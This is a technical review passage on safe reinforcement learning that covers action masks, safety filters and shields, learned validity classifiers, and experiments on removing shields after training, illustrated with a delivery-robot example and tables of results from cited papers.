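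Unlike Langlois and Everitt, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns the value of the action it proposed. Suppose the filter sends the delivery robot along the long route whenever the robot proposes the shortcut. The robot then learns that proposing either route earns 8, so it has no reason to prefer one. This is harmless while the filter is on, but without it the robot might cross the courtyard, so Oh and colleagues keep the same filter on after training.

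One paper tested two filters on a simulated car in two driving tasks, with five training runs per method. The first filter used simulation to check whether the car could still stop safely, and it prevented every violation. The second was learned and less reliable. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter. With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as it did without one. But the unfiltered car's episodes ended whenever it broke a safety rule, so it also lost the reward it could have earned later in the episode. The results therefore don't show that a car can be kept safe without losing reward when dangerous driving earns more.

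A designer who wants both safety and speed can combine a safety filter with pruning, but must apply the filter first. With β = 0.4, Abel and colleagues' rule will certainly remove the long route, because it is 2 points worse than the shortcut. If the filter then blocks the shortcut, the robot has no action left. When the filter runs first, the long route is the best remaining action and pruning removes only wandering. In tasks with several steps, the adviser's estimates must also assume that the agent follows the safety constraint in later steps. Otherwise, the rule may discard the best safe action in favour of one whose value depends on a dangerous move.

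## Masks for illegal moves in games

Designers can ban some actions without estimating any values, because the actions do nothing. In a strategy game, most commands that an untrained agent sends break the rules. It may try to move a unit from an empty square or buy an item without enough gold. The game discards the command, and the agent wastes a turn. *Invalid action masking* removes invalid commands before the agent chooses.

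Masking illegal moves is about the mildest policy restriction possible, since the game would have blocked them anyway. It preserves optimality as long as the mask follows the rules correctly and the agent can still wait legally, because an illegal command has the same effect as waiting.

Illegal commands are common because a neural network has a fixed list of outputs, while the legal moves change from state to state. Designers therefore let the network choose from every action that could ever be legal. In the video game Dota 2, there are 1,837,080 such actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) noted that the teams behind well-known game-playing agents already used masks but described them in only a few sentences. The paper aimed to explain why masking works and measure how much it helps.

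### From scores to a masked update

Their worked example has four actions and a single decision, which always earns a reward of 1. The network gives each action a score l, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a_i) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j).

If every score is 1, each action has a probability of 0.25. If the agent picks a₀, a policy gradient algorithm raises the score of a₀ in proportion to 1 − π(a₀) and lowers each other action's score in proportion to that action's probability. Both changes also scale with the return, which is 1 here.

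Now suppose a₂ is illegal. The mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ (illegal) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in score with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

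The mask shares out a₂'s probability among the legal actions and also freezes a₂'s score, because that score no longer affects what the agent does. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out the odd result that training lowers the score of a legal action that turns out badly, but never that of an illegal one. In the example, one masked update with a step size of 1 leaves the scores at 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. Removing the mask then would give the illegal action a₂ a probability of 23%, and the legal actions a₁ and a₃ only 16% each.

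Huang and Ontañón state that the masked update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The claim needs a proof because the mask comes from outside the network, and the policy gradient theorem applies only to policies that are differentiable in their parameters. In a given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is too, and the theorem applies.

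The proposition holds for any mask, whether it forbids an illegal chess move or the delivery robot's shortcut. It doesn't establish that masking speeds up learning, or that the agent will behave well once the mask is removed.

### Masks against penalties

The usual alternative to masking is to let the agent send illegal commands and subtract points for each one. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point each time its worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base.

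A command in μRTS has eight parts, including the square of the unit to act and the square of a unit to attack. This gives about 2.4 million possible commands on a 4×4 map and 3.1 billion on a 24×24 map. The agent usually has only two units, so a randomly chosen square contains one of them 12.5% of the time on the 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on the 24×24 map.

The mask covered only the acting unit and the attack target, so masked agents could still get other parts of a command wrong. The unmasked agents lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point per illegal command. Each version had four training runs of 500,000 steps. The table shows average scores at the end of training, using the best of the four penalty sizes on each map for the unmasked agents. For the last column, Huang and Ontañón trained agents with the mask and then tested them without it.

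| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

Even on the smallest map, only the 0.01 penalty reached 40. A penalty of 1 gave a score of 0, probably because it discouraged the agent from trying anything. On the larger maps, penalised agents usually stopped sending commands to squares without a unit of their own, but they never learned to harvest. They took between about 2,000 and 17,000 steps to find their first reward, compared with 250 to 400 for the masked agents. The text and the table give different values for one of the penalty figures, but both are at least thirty times the masked agent's time. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess training, notes that a penalty is equivalent to a strict mask only if it is infinite.

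Huang and Ontañón also tested the easy programming mistake of choosing actions with the masked probabilities but calculating the update with the unmasked ones. These agents scored between 38.5 and 59.6. The highest score came on the 4×4 map, where the agent exceeded 40 by learning to cross to the far side for extra resources. But the faulty update changed the policy much more abruptly than correct masking did. On the largest map, agents trained with it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

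A mask helps only to the extent that it removes useless choices. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) moved on to the full game, in which the agent also has to defeat an opponent. The paper gives the number of possible commands for one unit as about 50 million, though its formula yields more than 100 million. Masking only the type of action, such as "move" or "attack", had little effect. Masking the details as well, such as the direction of the move, improved performance considerably. After about 60 hours of training on a single machine, the best agent, which combined full masking with other techniques, won 91% of its games against programs that included past competition entries.

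### Taking the mask away

The scores without the mask are lower, but well above zero. Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask keep useful behaviour after it is removed, and that they still outperform agents trained with penalties. The second claim holds on the three larger maps, but on the 4×4 map the agent trained with the 0.01 penalty scored 40 and the agent without its mask scored 33.5.

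Most of the loss came from commands to squares with no unit. In episodes of at most 200 steps, the agents sent about 64 of these commands per episode on the 4×4 map, 129 on the 10×10 map, 165 on the 16×16 map and 150 on the 24×24 map.

The greater number of squares without a usable unit on larger maps may explain part of the pattern. Suppose training has raised the score of the right unit's square to 5 above that of every other square. On the 4×4 map, the 14 squares without a usable unit then have a combined probability of 9%. On the 24×24 map, the 574 such squares have a combined probability of 79%, although the gap in scores is the same.

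In a game, this loss is tolerable because an illegal command only wastes a turn. The score also reflects the whole loss, so a designer can see it drop from 40 to 17 and decide whether to restore the mask.

A mask that prevents harm is different, because removing it may not lower the average reward. Suppose the delivery robot trains with its dangerous shortcut masked. Its scores end at 2 for the long route and −2 for wandering, while the shortcut's score stays at its starting value of 0. With the mask on, the robot takes the long route on 98% of trips and earns 7.86 on average. With the mask off, it takes the shortcut on 12% of trips and earns 8.11 on average, but it now has about six collisions in 1,000 trips.

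### Why unmasked agents stop trying rare actions

Huang and Ontañón's proposition explains why masked training is sound, but not why unmasked training does so badly. In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues identified one cause, which they call valid action suppression.

In one example, an agent has to walk to the right along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which works only at the staircase. In the corridor, "descend" achieves nothing, so training lowers its score there. But the same network weights produce the scores in every state, and the staircase looks similar to the corridor in the network's internal representation. The score of "descend" therefore falls at the staircase too, before the agent has ever been there. When the agent first reaches the staircase, it is very unlikely to try "descend".

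Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of "descend" at the staircase s* after T updates:

π_T(descend | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n.

Here n is the number of actions, all equally likely at the start. K_T is the total suppression, and each update adds

κ = η φ(s*) · E[ π(a|s) |A(s, a)| φ(s) ],

where a is "descend", η is the step size and φ(s) is the list of numbers that represents state s inside the network. The advantage A(s, a) is negative here and measures how much worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour. The average is over the states the agent visits. Suppression is therefore fastest when the agent often tries the action in the wrong place, when doing so costs a lot, and when those places resemble s*.

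The proof assumes that an invalid action is always worse than the best valid one, and that κ stays positive until the agent first reaches s*. It also treats the representation φ as fixed, although it changes during training in a real network.

The experiments showed the predicted decline. Craftax, a survival game, has 43 actions, so "descend" starts with a probability of about 0.023. Without a mask, its probability at staircases fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. The bound gives 0.0001 when K_T reaches about 5.4. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

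A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that it keeps any action's probability from falling to zero. The guaranteed minimum is exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. Their strongest agent used β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999. With r_max = 1, the minimum is e^(−500,000), which is too small to help in practice. A larger bonus would raise the minimum, but the agent would then waste more moves on random actions.

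Suppression mostly delays learning rather than preventing it. In Craftax, the unmasked agents eventually reached enough staircases to relearn the action, and after a billion steps the masked agents were only 4% to 13% ahead. The gap was far larger in μRTS, but those agents trained for only 500,000 steps, and on the largest map only 2 of the 576 squares held a usable unit. By comparison, 12% to 19% of actions are valid in a typical Craftax state. A mask's value thus seems to depend on how rare valid actions are and how long the agent can train.

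### Replacing the rules with a learned mask

Masking requires knowing which actions are valid at every step. A game program can supply this information, but a robot in the field may not have it. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which actions are valid. The classifier shares its internal representation with the policy and learns from labels provided by the game's rules. It allows an action if it estimates a probability above 0.5 that the action is valid. Training gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour more.

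The table shows Craftax scores for three kinds of network. The last two columns show results for the same agent, which was trained with both the game's true mask and the classifier. It runs with the true mask in the first of these columns and with the learned mask in the second.

| Network | Trained and run without a mask | Trained and run with the true mask | With classifier, true mask | With classifier, learned mask |
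|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Zabounidis and colleagues report that running without the true mask lowers the score by 2%, based on a comparison of 43.2 with 43.9. But these scores come from different agents, and the one that scored 43.9 never had a mask. When the agent with the classifier switched from the true mask to the learned one, its score fell 11%, from 48.8 to 43.2. The same switch lowered the recurrent network's score by 4% and barely changed the simple network's.

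They also report that ordinary masked agents drop to −0.9 without the true mask. These agents had to use masks predicted by an untrained classifier, which may have blocked many of the actions they needed. In Huang and Ontañón's removal test, by contrast, the agent could choose any action.

Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that a learned mask doesn't make the final agent better than one trained without masks. But it makes training steadier and provides an explicit model of which actions are valid, which people can inspect and correct. The researchers expect it to be most useful for moving an agent from simulation to physical hardware, where information about validity may be hard to obtain or unavailable.

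### Two meanings of "valid"

The definition of "valid" matters on real hardware. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid if it is both applicable and safe. An action is applicable if its preconditions hold. For example, a character must be standing on a staircase to descend it. An action is safe if it does not lead to a catastrophic outcome, such as entering lava. Other work in this field usually uses "valid" to mean only that the rules or physics allow the action.

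Their code for Craftax combines the two meanings in one check, which blocks movement into solid blocks, water or lava. Walking into a wall wastes a turn. In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game, touching lava ends the episode, and the movement rule blocks only lava.

The theory fits only part of this definition. It requires every invalid action to be worse than the best valid one, so it covers an unsafe action only if the reward already discourages it. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that invalid actions cannot accomplish anything useful. That is true of descending where there are no stairs, and of entering lava, because a dead character earns nothing more. But it is false for the delivery robot's shortcut, which is unsafe and still earns 10 points, compared with 8 for the long route. Unmasked training would make the robot more likely to take the shortcut, not less.

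The significance of the 2% loss also depends on the kind of error. If the classifier misjudges whether an action is applicable, the character may miss a staircase or try to make a tool without wood, which only loses points. If it misjudges whether an action is safe, the score doesn't measure how often the agent did something dangerous.

Suppose a learned mask lowers the delivery robot's average reward by 2%, from 8 to 7.84. The robot may be wandering on 2% of its trips and never entering the courtyard. Or it may be taking the shortcut on 10% of trips and wandering on 4.5%. The average would be the same, but the robot would have five collisions in 1,000 trips.

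The classifier's accuracy of about 99% doesn't settle the question either. With 43 actions to label in each state, a 1% error rate means nearly one wrong label every two states, on average. The accuracy figure also counts wrongly blocking a staircase and wrongly permitting a step into lava as one error each. The training method weights errors by their effect on the agent's behaviour, not by how much harm they cause. A designer who wanted a learned safety mask would need to know how often it permits dangerous actions. Requiring a probability well above 0.5 before permitting a risky action would make these errors rarer, but it would also block some harmless moves.

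Other researchers also combine the meanings. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mask "infeasible" actions, a term that a footnote extends to unsafe, unethical and generally undesirable actions. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) traces the rejection of invalid actions to shielding, a safety technique, but uses masks to avoid futile actions that would lengthen training. The techniques overlap, since a shield for a finite list of actions can itself be a mask, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

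Sometimes a rule about legal moves is a safety rule. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a traffic-light controller whose mask allows only legal changes between signal phases that don't conflict. An illegal phase could send cars into each other's path. The designer has to ask what would happen if the agent carried out a forbidden action, because not every illegal action is dangerous.

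### Learning the rules by breaking them

If no program can supply the mask, the agent may have to learn it from its own mistakes. Han and colleagues studied puzzles such as Sudoku, in which the agent fills one cell at a time. The designer supplies the rules, such as that a number may not appear twice in the same row, but the agent must learn to recognise the state of the board, sometimes from images of handwritten digits. After each move, it finds out only whether the move broke a rule.

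The method encodes how the rules connect different moves, so an agent can learn a lot from a single mistake. In one test, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a single illegal move. Their method lowered the probability of four related moves, while a Lagrangian version of PPO lowered only the probability of the move it was trained on.

Across 16 puzzles, between 0.1% and 6.1% of the method's training episodes contained a violation. The rate was 1.5% for placing ten queens on a chessboard so that none could attack another, while PPO and its Lagrangian version both had rates of 100.0%. A 1.5% rate is excellent for a puzzle, but if "infeasible" meant unsafe, as the footnote allows, the agent would do something dangerous in about one training episode in 67.

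In their October 2026 paper on masked MDPs, Reboul and colleagues have the agent discover the rules. They contrast this with CMDPs, where an agent may have to sample an action many times to estimate its cost and may keep violating a rule within its budget. In a masked MDP, one attempt shows whether an action is valid, so the agent needs neither repeated samples nor a violation budget.

In their model, d known numbers φ describe each action in each state, and d hidden numbers u describe the rule. An action is valid if the score φ · u is positive, and trying an action reveals its exact score. Suppose d = 2. The agent tries an action with φ = (1, 0) and sees a score of 0.6, then tries one with φ = (0, 1) and sees −0.5. It now knows u = (0.6, −0.5) and can work out the rest of the mask without further tests. An action with φ = (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.05 and is valid, while one with φ = (0.4, 0.6)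 scores −0.06 and is invalid. Until the agent has enough scores to determine u, it sorts actions into those it can prove valid, those it can prove invalid and those it still has to test.

Some of this learning is unavoidably expensive. Reboul and colleagues prove that for some masked MDPs, every algorithm can lose at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

in expected reward over T episodes, compared with an agent that knows the mask. H is the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most 1 point. The proof uses a task that resembles a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which opens. The agent has to pick a door at the start of each episode, and a wrong choice forfeits all H points. Failing at one door reveals nothing about which of the others opens.

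With 20 doors and 10 steps, the formula gives a loss of at least 50 points. An agent that tries the doors in random order picks 9.5 wrong ones and loses 95 points on average. The optimistic algorithm, which assumes that untested actions are valid, is guaranteed to lose at most 210 points. So in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the optimistic one by more than a constant factor.

Many tasks offer ways to test an action with less reward at risk, and the planning algorithm searches for them. It treats each untested action as if it gave a fixed reward λ and ended the episode. It then finds the smallest λ at which such a plan matches the best outcome still possible. In Reboul and colleagues' example of a safe route with 10 steps, a test at the start requires λ = 10, because a failure there would leave the agent with nothing. At the end of the route, the agent has already collected 8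 points, so a test requires only λ = 2. The algorithm therefore takes the safe route first and tests the action at the end.

Reboul and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated problems in which the mask changed slightly from one task to the next. Both algorithms did much better when they started with information about the old mask, and planning usually had the lower loss.

This approach works only if each test shows conclusively whether an action is valid. One trip across the delivery robot's courtyard can't show this, because 95% of crossings end without a collision. After one such crossing, the method would wrongly mark the shortcut as valid. The robot would have to cross 59 times to have a 95% chance of at least one collision.

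### Does a mask keep the agent ignorant?

In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (2026), Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues argue that an agent using a mask in a computer network may never learn what a rule depends on, because it never breaks the rule. They simulated cars on a highway that send sensor data to small roadside servers for processing. An agent assigns each car's task to a server, which must have enough processor capacity, memory and disk space. One version of the agent used a mask. The other could choose any server but received a penalty for infeasible choices.

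In training, the masked agent's reward levelled off at about 280 after 500,000 steps, while the unmasked agent needed about 900,000 steps and reached only 240 to 250. The unmasked agent chose infeasible actions about 65% of the time at its worst point in training and about 3% of the time at the end.

Sayegh and colleagues then estimated how much each input influenced the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine feasibility, such as a server's free capacity, accounted for 60% of the total influence in the unmasked agent and 52% in the masked one. They also tested the agents under harder conditions. With server numbers close to those in training, the masked agent placed slightly more tasks. When they divided the same total capacity among seven or more servers, the masked agent's success rate dropped sharply, while the unmasked agent's declined gradually. The masked agent's performance also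 declined faster as the number of cars increased.

The influence figures are limited evidence on their own. The 8-percentage-point gap is larger than the reported spread for either agent (about 3 points for the unmasked one and 6 for the masked one), but it may depend on how the researchers grouped the inputs, as they acknowledge. The drop under new conditions is better evidence that the masked agent's policy lacked something. If the mask stayed on during those tests, the agent couldn't have made infeasible assignments, so it must have chosen badly among the feasible servers, perhaps by filling them in a way that left no room for later tasks.

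Zabounidis and colleagues found related evidence inside their networks. After ordinary masked training, the network represented states where an action was valid much like states where it was invalid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher. Adding the classifier reduced the correlation to about 0.4.

Their method also lets the network learn which actions are forbidden without the agent ever taking one, because the classifier learns from labels while the mask stays on. Sayegh and colleagues' unmasked agent had to learn by attempting infeasible tasks. A server can reject thousands of those without harm, but an agent can't safely learn about pedestrians by trial and error. For a safety constraint, the designer could train such a classifier and still keep the original mask in place after training.

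## Safety shields, and a shield switched off after training

In a game, the rules determine which moves are legal, so a program can produce the mask directly. Dangerous actions are harder to list, because the action that makes a crash unavoidable may come long before the crash. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed identifying these actions in advance in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield blocks any action that could make a later safety violation unavoidable, both during training and in use.

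### Braking before the cliff

Their example is a car heading towards a cliff. The shield has to slow the car down well before the edge.

Suppose the road is divided into squares. At each step the car can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. A car at speed 3 that brakes as hard as it can moves 2 squares, then 1, and then stops, so it needs 3 free squares ahead. With only 2 it can't avoid a crash, so the shield has to act earlier. At speed 3 with 5 free squares ahead, keeping the same speed would leave the car with 2, so the shield permits only braking.

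To compute such limits, a designer supplies a specification and a model of the environment. The specification is a set of rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The rule for closing the valve is

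G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

where G means "always" and each X moves one second ahead. If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed for the two seconds after that.

The model lists what the environment might do, without probabilities. It has to be conservative, meaning it may include events that never happen but must include every event that can. For the tank, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and out at 0 to 1 litre per second.

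A program then combines the rules and the model into a game. In each round, the environment does anything the model permits, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if it breaks a rule. The program first marks the states that break a rule. It then marks the states from which the environment can force the controller into a marked state in one round, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state.

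The tank game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. The designer doesn't have to work out either limit, since both follow from the rules and the model.

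The valve rule depends on how long the valve has had its current setting, so a set of allowed actions based only on the water level couldn't enforce it. The shield therefore keeps its own record of recent events. Alshiekh and colleagues show that standard learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees if the agent can also see this record.

### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never lets the agent break the specification. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation the agent can't prevent. A shield built from a cruder model therefore blocks more harmless actions. Unlike a budget on expected cost, the shield treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a 5% risk.

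The guarantee no longer holds if the environment departs from the model. Suppose the tank starts leaking 3 litres per second. The game counts any such departure as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model. Every later action then counts as winning too, so the shield stops blocking anything. A designer would need a separate alarm to detect the departure.

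The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe system needs a verified perception module, whose errors stay within known bounds.

Finally, the specification has to describe the harm that matters. In temporal logic, a "safety specification" is any rule whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps, whether or not the violation hurts anyone. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments uses *Seaquest*, a video game about a submarine that picks up divers. The experiment's two "safety properties" protect no one outside the game. They require the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out and forbid it to surface if it has enough oxygen but no divers on board.

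### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, like an action mask. A *post-posed* shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second kind works even with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

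With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what reward to give an unsafe action that the shield replaces. If it gets the reward of its safe replacement, the agent doesn't learn to avoid it, as with Oh and colleagues' filter. If it gets a penalty instead, the agent may still propose some unsafe actions at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

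Krasowski and colleagues divide provably safe methods into replacement, projection and masking. Suppose steering commands range from −10 to 10, only those from −4 to 4 are currently safe, and the agent's network outputs 8.

| Method | Command carried out |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a fail-safe action | A preset safe command, such as 0 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | Any command from −4 to 4 |
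| Projection | 4, the closest safe command |
| Masking | 3.2 |

Masking here shrinks the full range to fit the safe range, so it would also change a safe output of 2 to 0.8. Krasowski and colleagues introduced this version because earlier masks worked only with separate actions, such as "left" and "right". This version requires both ranges to have the same centre.

They compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after training converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection. A penalty for each intervention improved the results further. Projection had practical problems because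 it often moves the agent to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain and small numerical errors matter.

These tasks suit safety methods because the safe states surround the balance point the agent is trying to reach, so an agent that stays safe is also close to its goal. A courier task in which the fastest route is dangerous would be a harder test.

### Is the filter part of the agent or its surroundings?

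*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways to treat the filter in projection. A designer can treat it as part of the environment, so the agent learns about it only from results. Or the designer can make it the last step of the policy, so the learning algorithm calculates how a change in the agent's output would change the corrected action.

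Both versions have a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. In the steering example, the filter changes outputs of 5, 8 and 10 to 4, so all three earn the same reward. If the best command is 3, an agent that outputs 8 gets no sign that it should steer less, because 7 would have the same result. When the filter is part of the policy, the calculated effect of changing 8 to 7 is exactly zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the agent relies on a learned estimate of each action's value, and errors in this estimate can still push the agent in a useful direction.

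The researchers prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. For some algorithms with random policies, the updates are also identical. The versions differ for algorithms whose policy picks one fixed action in each state. The table shows average results for one of these, TD3, without any remedy for aliasing. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Return, filter in environment | Return, filter in policy | Corrections per test episode, filter in environment |
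|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 0.01 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | 194 |
| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | 84 |
| Home energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | 17 |

A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's output and the corrected action. With such remedies, the best version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the best version with the filter in the environment on all four tasks. But putting the filter in the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

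The filter checks every action in both versions, so the choice affects how well the agent learns but not whether its actions are safe. The last column of the table shows how much the agents relied on the filter. The drone's filter corrected almost every action of a fully trained agent.

### A mask written for safety

In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to solving a game. The designer writes one condition for each action, based only on the present and the past. For the water tank, the agent may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve is either already open or has been closed for at least three seconds. A mask removes the actions whose conditions are false. Because its purpose is safety, the mask stays on in training and in use.

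Varricchione and colleagues prove that such conditions can reproduce any shield, given the same information. They are also much faster to compute, since the time to build a shield can grow extremely fast with the length of the specification. However, the designer now has to work out the 93-litre limit. If the designer writes 95 by mistake, the mask will enforce that limit and the tank may overflow.

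In one experiment, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party. It was not allowed to give alcohol to children or to serve any guest a second drink or snack. An agent that earned extra reward for following these rules broke them a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent could not break them, and it also learned to complete all its deliveries sooner.

### Why shields often speed up learning

Alshiekh and colleagues also found that shields often made learning faster.

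| Task | What the shield prevents | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid world | Crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Faster |
| Larger grid world | Crashes into walls or a moving opponent | Faster, but only one version found the best path |
| Simulated car | Crashes into walls | Faster |
| *Seaquest* | Running out of oxygen, and surfacing too early | No change |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry and rapid valve changes | Same final result, reached much sooner |

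This gain can have several causes. Krasowski and colleagues cite the smaller set of actions the agent has to explore, but they add that an unprotected agent may sometimes learn more about its environment because it also sees what unsafe actions do. When a crash ends the episode, preventing crashes gives the agent more time to find a reward. In the grid worlds, the agent also updated its estimates for at least two actions whenever the shield corrected it, and for up to four when it submitted three ranked choices. These extra updates may account for some of the gain there.

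None of these mechanisms requires the shield to be correct. If the simulated car's shield recognised only three of the four walls, it would still prevent many crashes, so the car would probably still learn faster than without a shield. But the car could hit the fourth wall.

A correct shield can also leave the learning curve unchanged, as in *Seaquest*. In the larger grid world, all the shielded agents avoided crashes, but only the one that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path, while the others settled on worse routes.

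Showing that a shield works requires both the proof and evidence that the model and specification fit the real environment. The absence of crashes in these grid worlds adds little evidence, because the researchers built the shields from exact models of them. It confirms that the program works as designed, but a designer with only an approximate model of a real street would need to check that model against the street.

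### Shields for agents with limited sight

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extended shields to agents that can't observe the full state of their environment. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in, given what it has seen and done, and permits an action only if the agent can stay safe after taking it, whichever of those states it is in. If a robot might be on either of two squares, and moving south from one of them could lead into a trap, the shield blocks the move south.

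The specification requires that the agent never enter certain "avoid" states and always be able to reach a goal. The shield doesn't need probabilities, but for this kind of specification its model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible. If the model includes an impossible transition that seems to lead to the goal, the shield could let the agent into a dead end. If the specification only lists states to avoid, extra transitions do no harm, because they only make the shield more cautious.

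Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated tasks.

| Task | Goal | What the agent must avoid | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock | Collecting a dangerous rock | 10 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid on limited energy | Hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 0 |
| Evade | Reach an escape door | A faster robot | 0 |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner | Patrolling robots | 1,000 |
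| Intercept | Meet another robot | Letting that robot leave the grid | 1,000 |
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze | Traps | 1,000 |

The shield treats both a collision and a robot leaving the grid in Intercept as states to avoid. A collision could be dangerous outside a simulation, but a robot leaving the grid only means that the agent has failed its task.

Computing the shields took between 2 seconds and about 3 minutes. The researchers trained agents with five algorithms. They report the most detail for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, which they ran for 5,000 episodes. The shielded agents never violated the specification, and with REINFORCE they also learned faster on most tasks.

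In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random hits a trap after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but with one it can't hit a trap and reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so even an untrained agent regularly finds the reward. In Evade, the shield raises a random agent's chance of reaching the door only from about 1% to 8%, and the trained agent improved only slightly.

Some of the speed a shield adds may have nothing to do with preventing harm. Carr and colleagues describe an environment with three regions: a harmless dead end, one that always leads to the goal, and one that carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the useful region only a third of the time, while a shielded agent always does. Blocking the risky region is a safety constraint, but blocking the dead end only saves trials, as the ban on wandering does for the delivery robot.

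Information alone did not produce the same benefit. In one test on Obstacle, an unshielded agent received its observations, the list of states it might be in and the list of actions the shield would permit, but could ignore them. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the basic observations.

Evade also shows that average reward may be a poor measure of safety. The shield blocks actions that have only a very low probability of causing a collision. An unshielded agent that takes these actions usually doesn't collide, so its average reward is similar to that of a shielded agent.

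### Turning the shield off

Carr and colleagues then tested whether an agent could manage without the shield after learning with it. In one version, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. In the other, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so that the agent could learn from the consequences of actions the shield would have blocked.

| REINFORCE agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
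|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The original caption labels these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. On that reading, the trained agent without a shield violated the specification in about 20% of episodes, compared with 10% after sudden removal of the shield and 0.1% after gradual removal.

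Suddenly removing the shield after 1,000 episodes worked badly. The shield had prevented all violations until then, but the agent committed 1,867 in the remaining 4,000 episodes, nearly one for every two. The agent had learned which permitted actions worked best, but not which other actions to avoid. Agents trained with game masks have a similar problem because training never lowers the score of a masked move.

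Gradual removal worked far better, and the agent's reward stayed close to that of the agent with a permanent shield. However, the agent whose shield was gradually removed violated the specification, which the permanently shielded agent never did.

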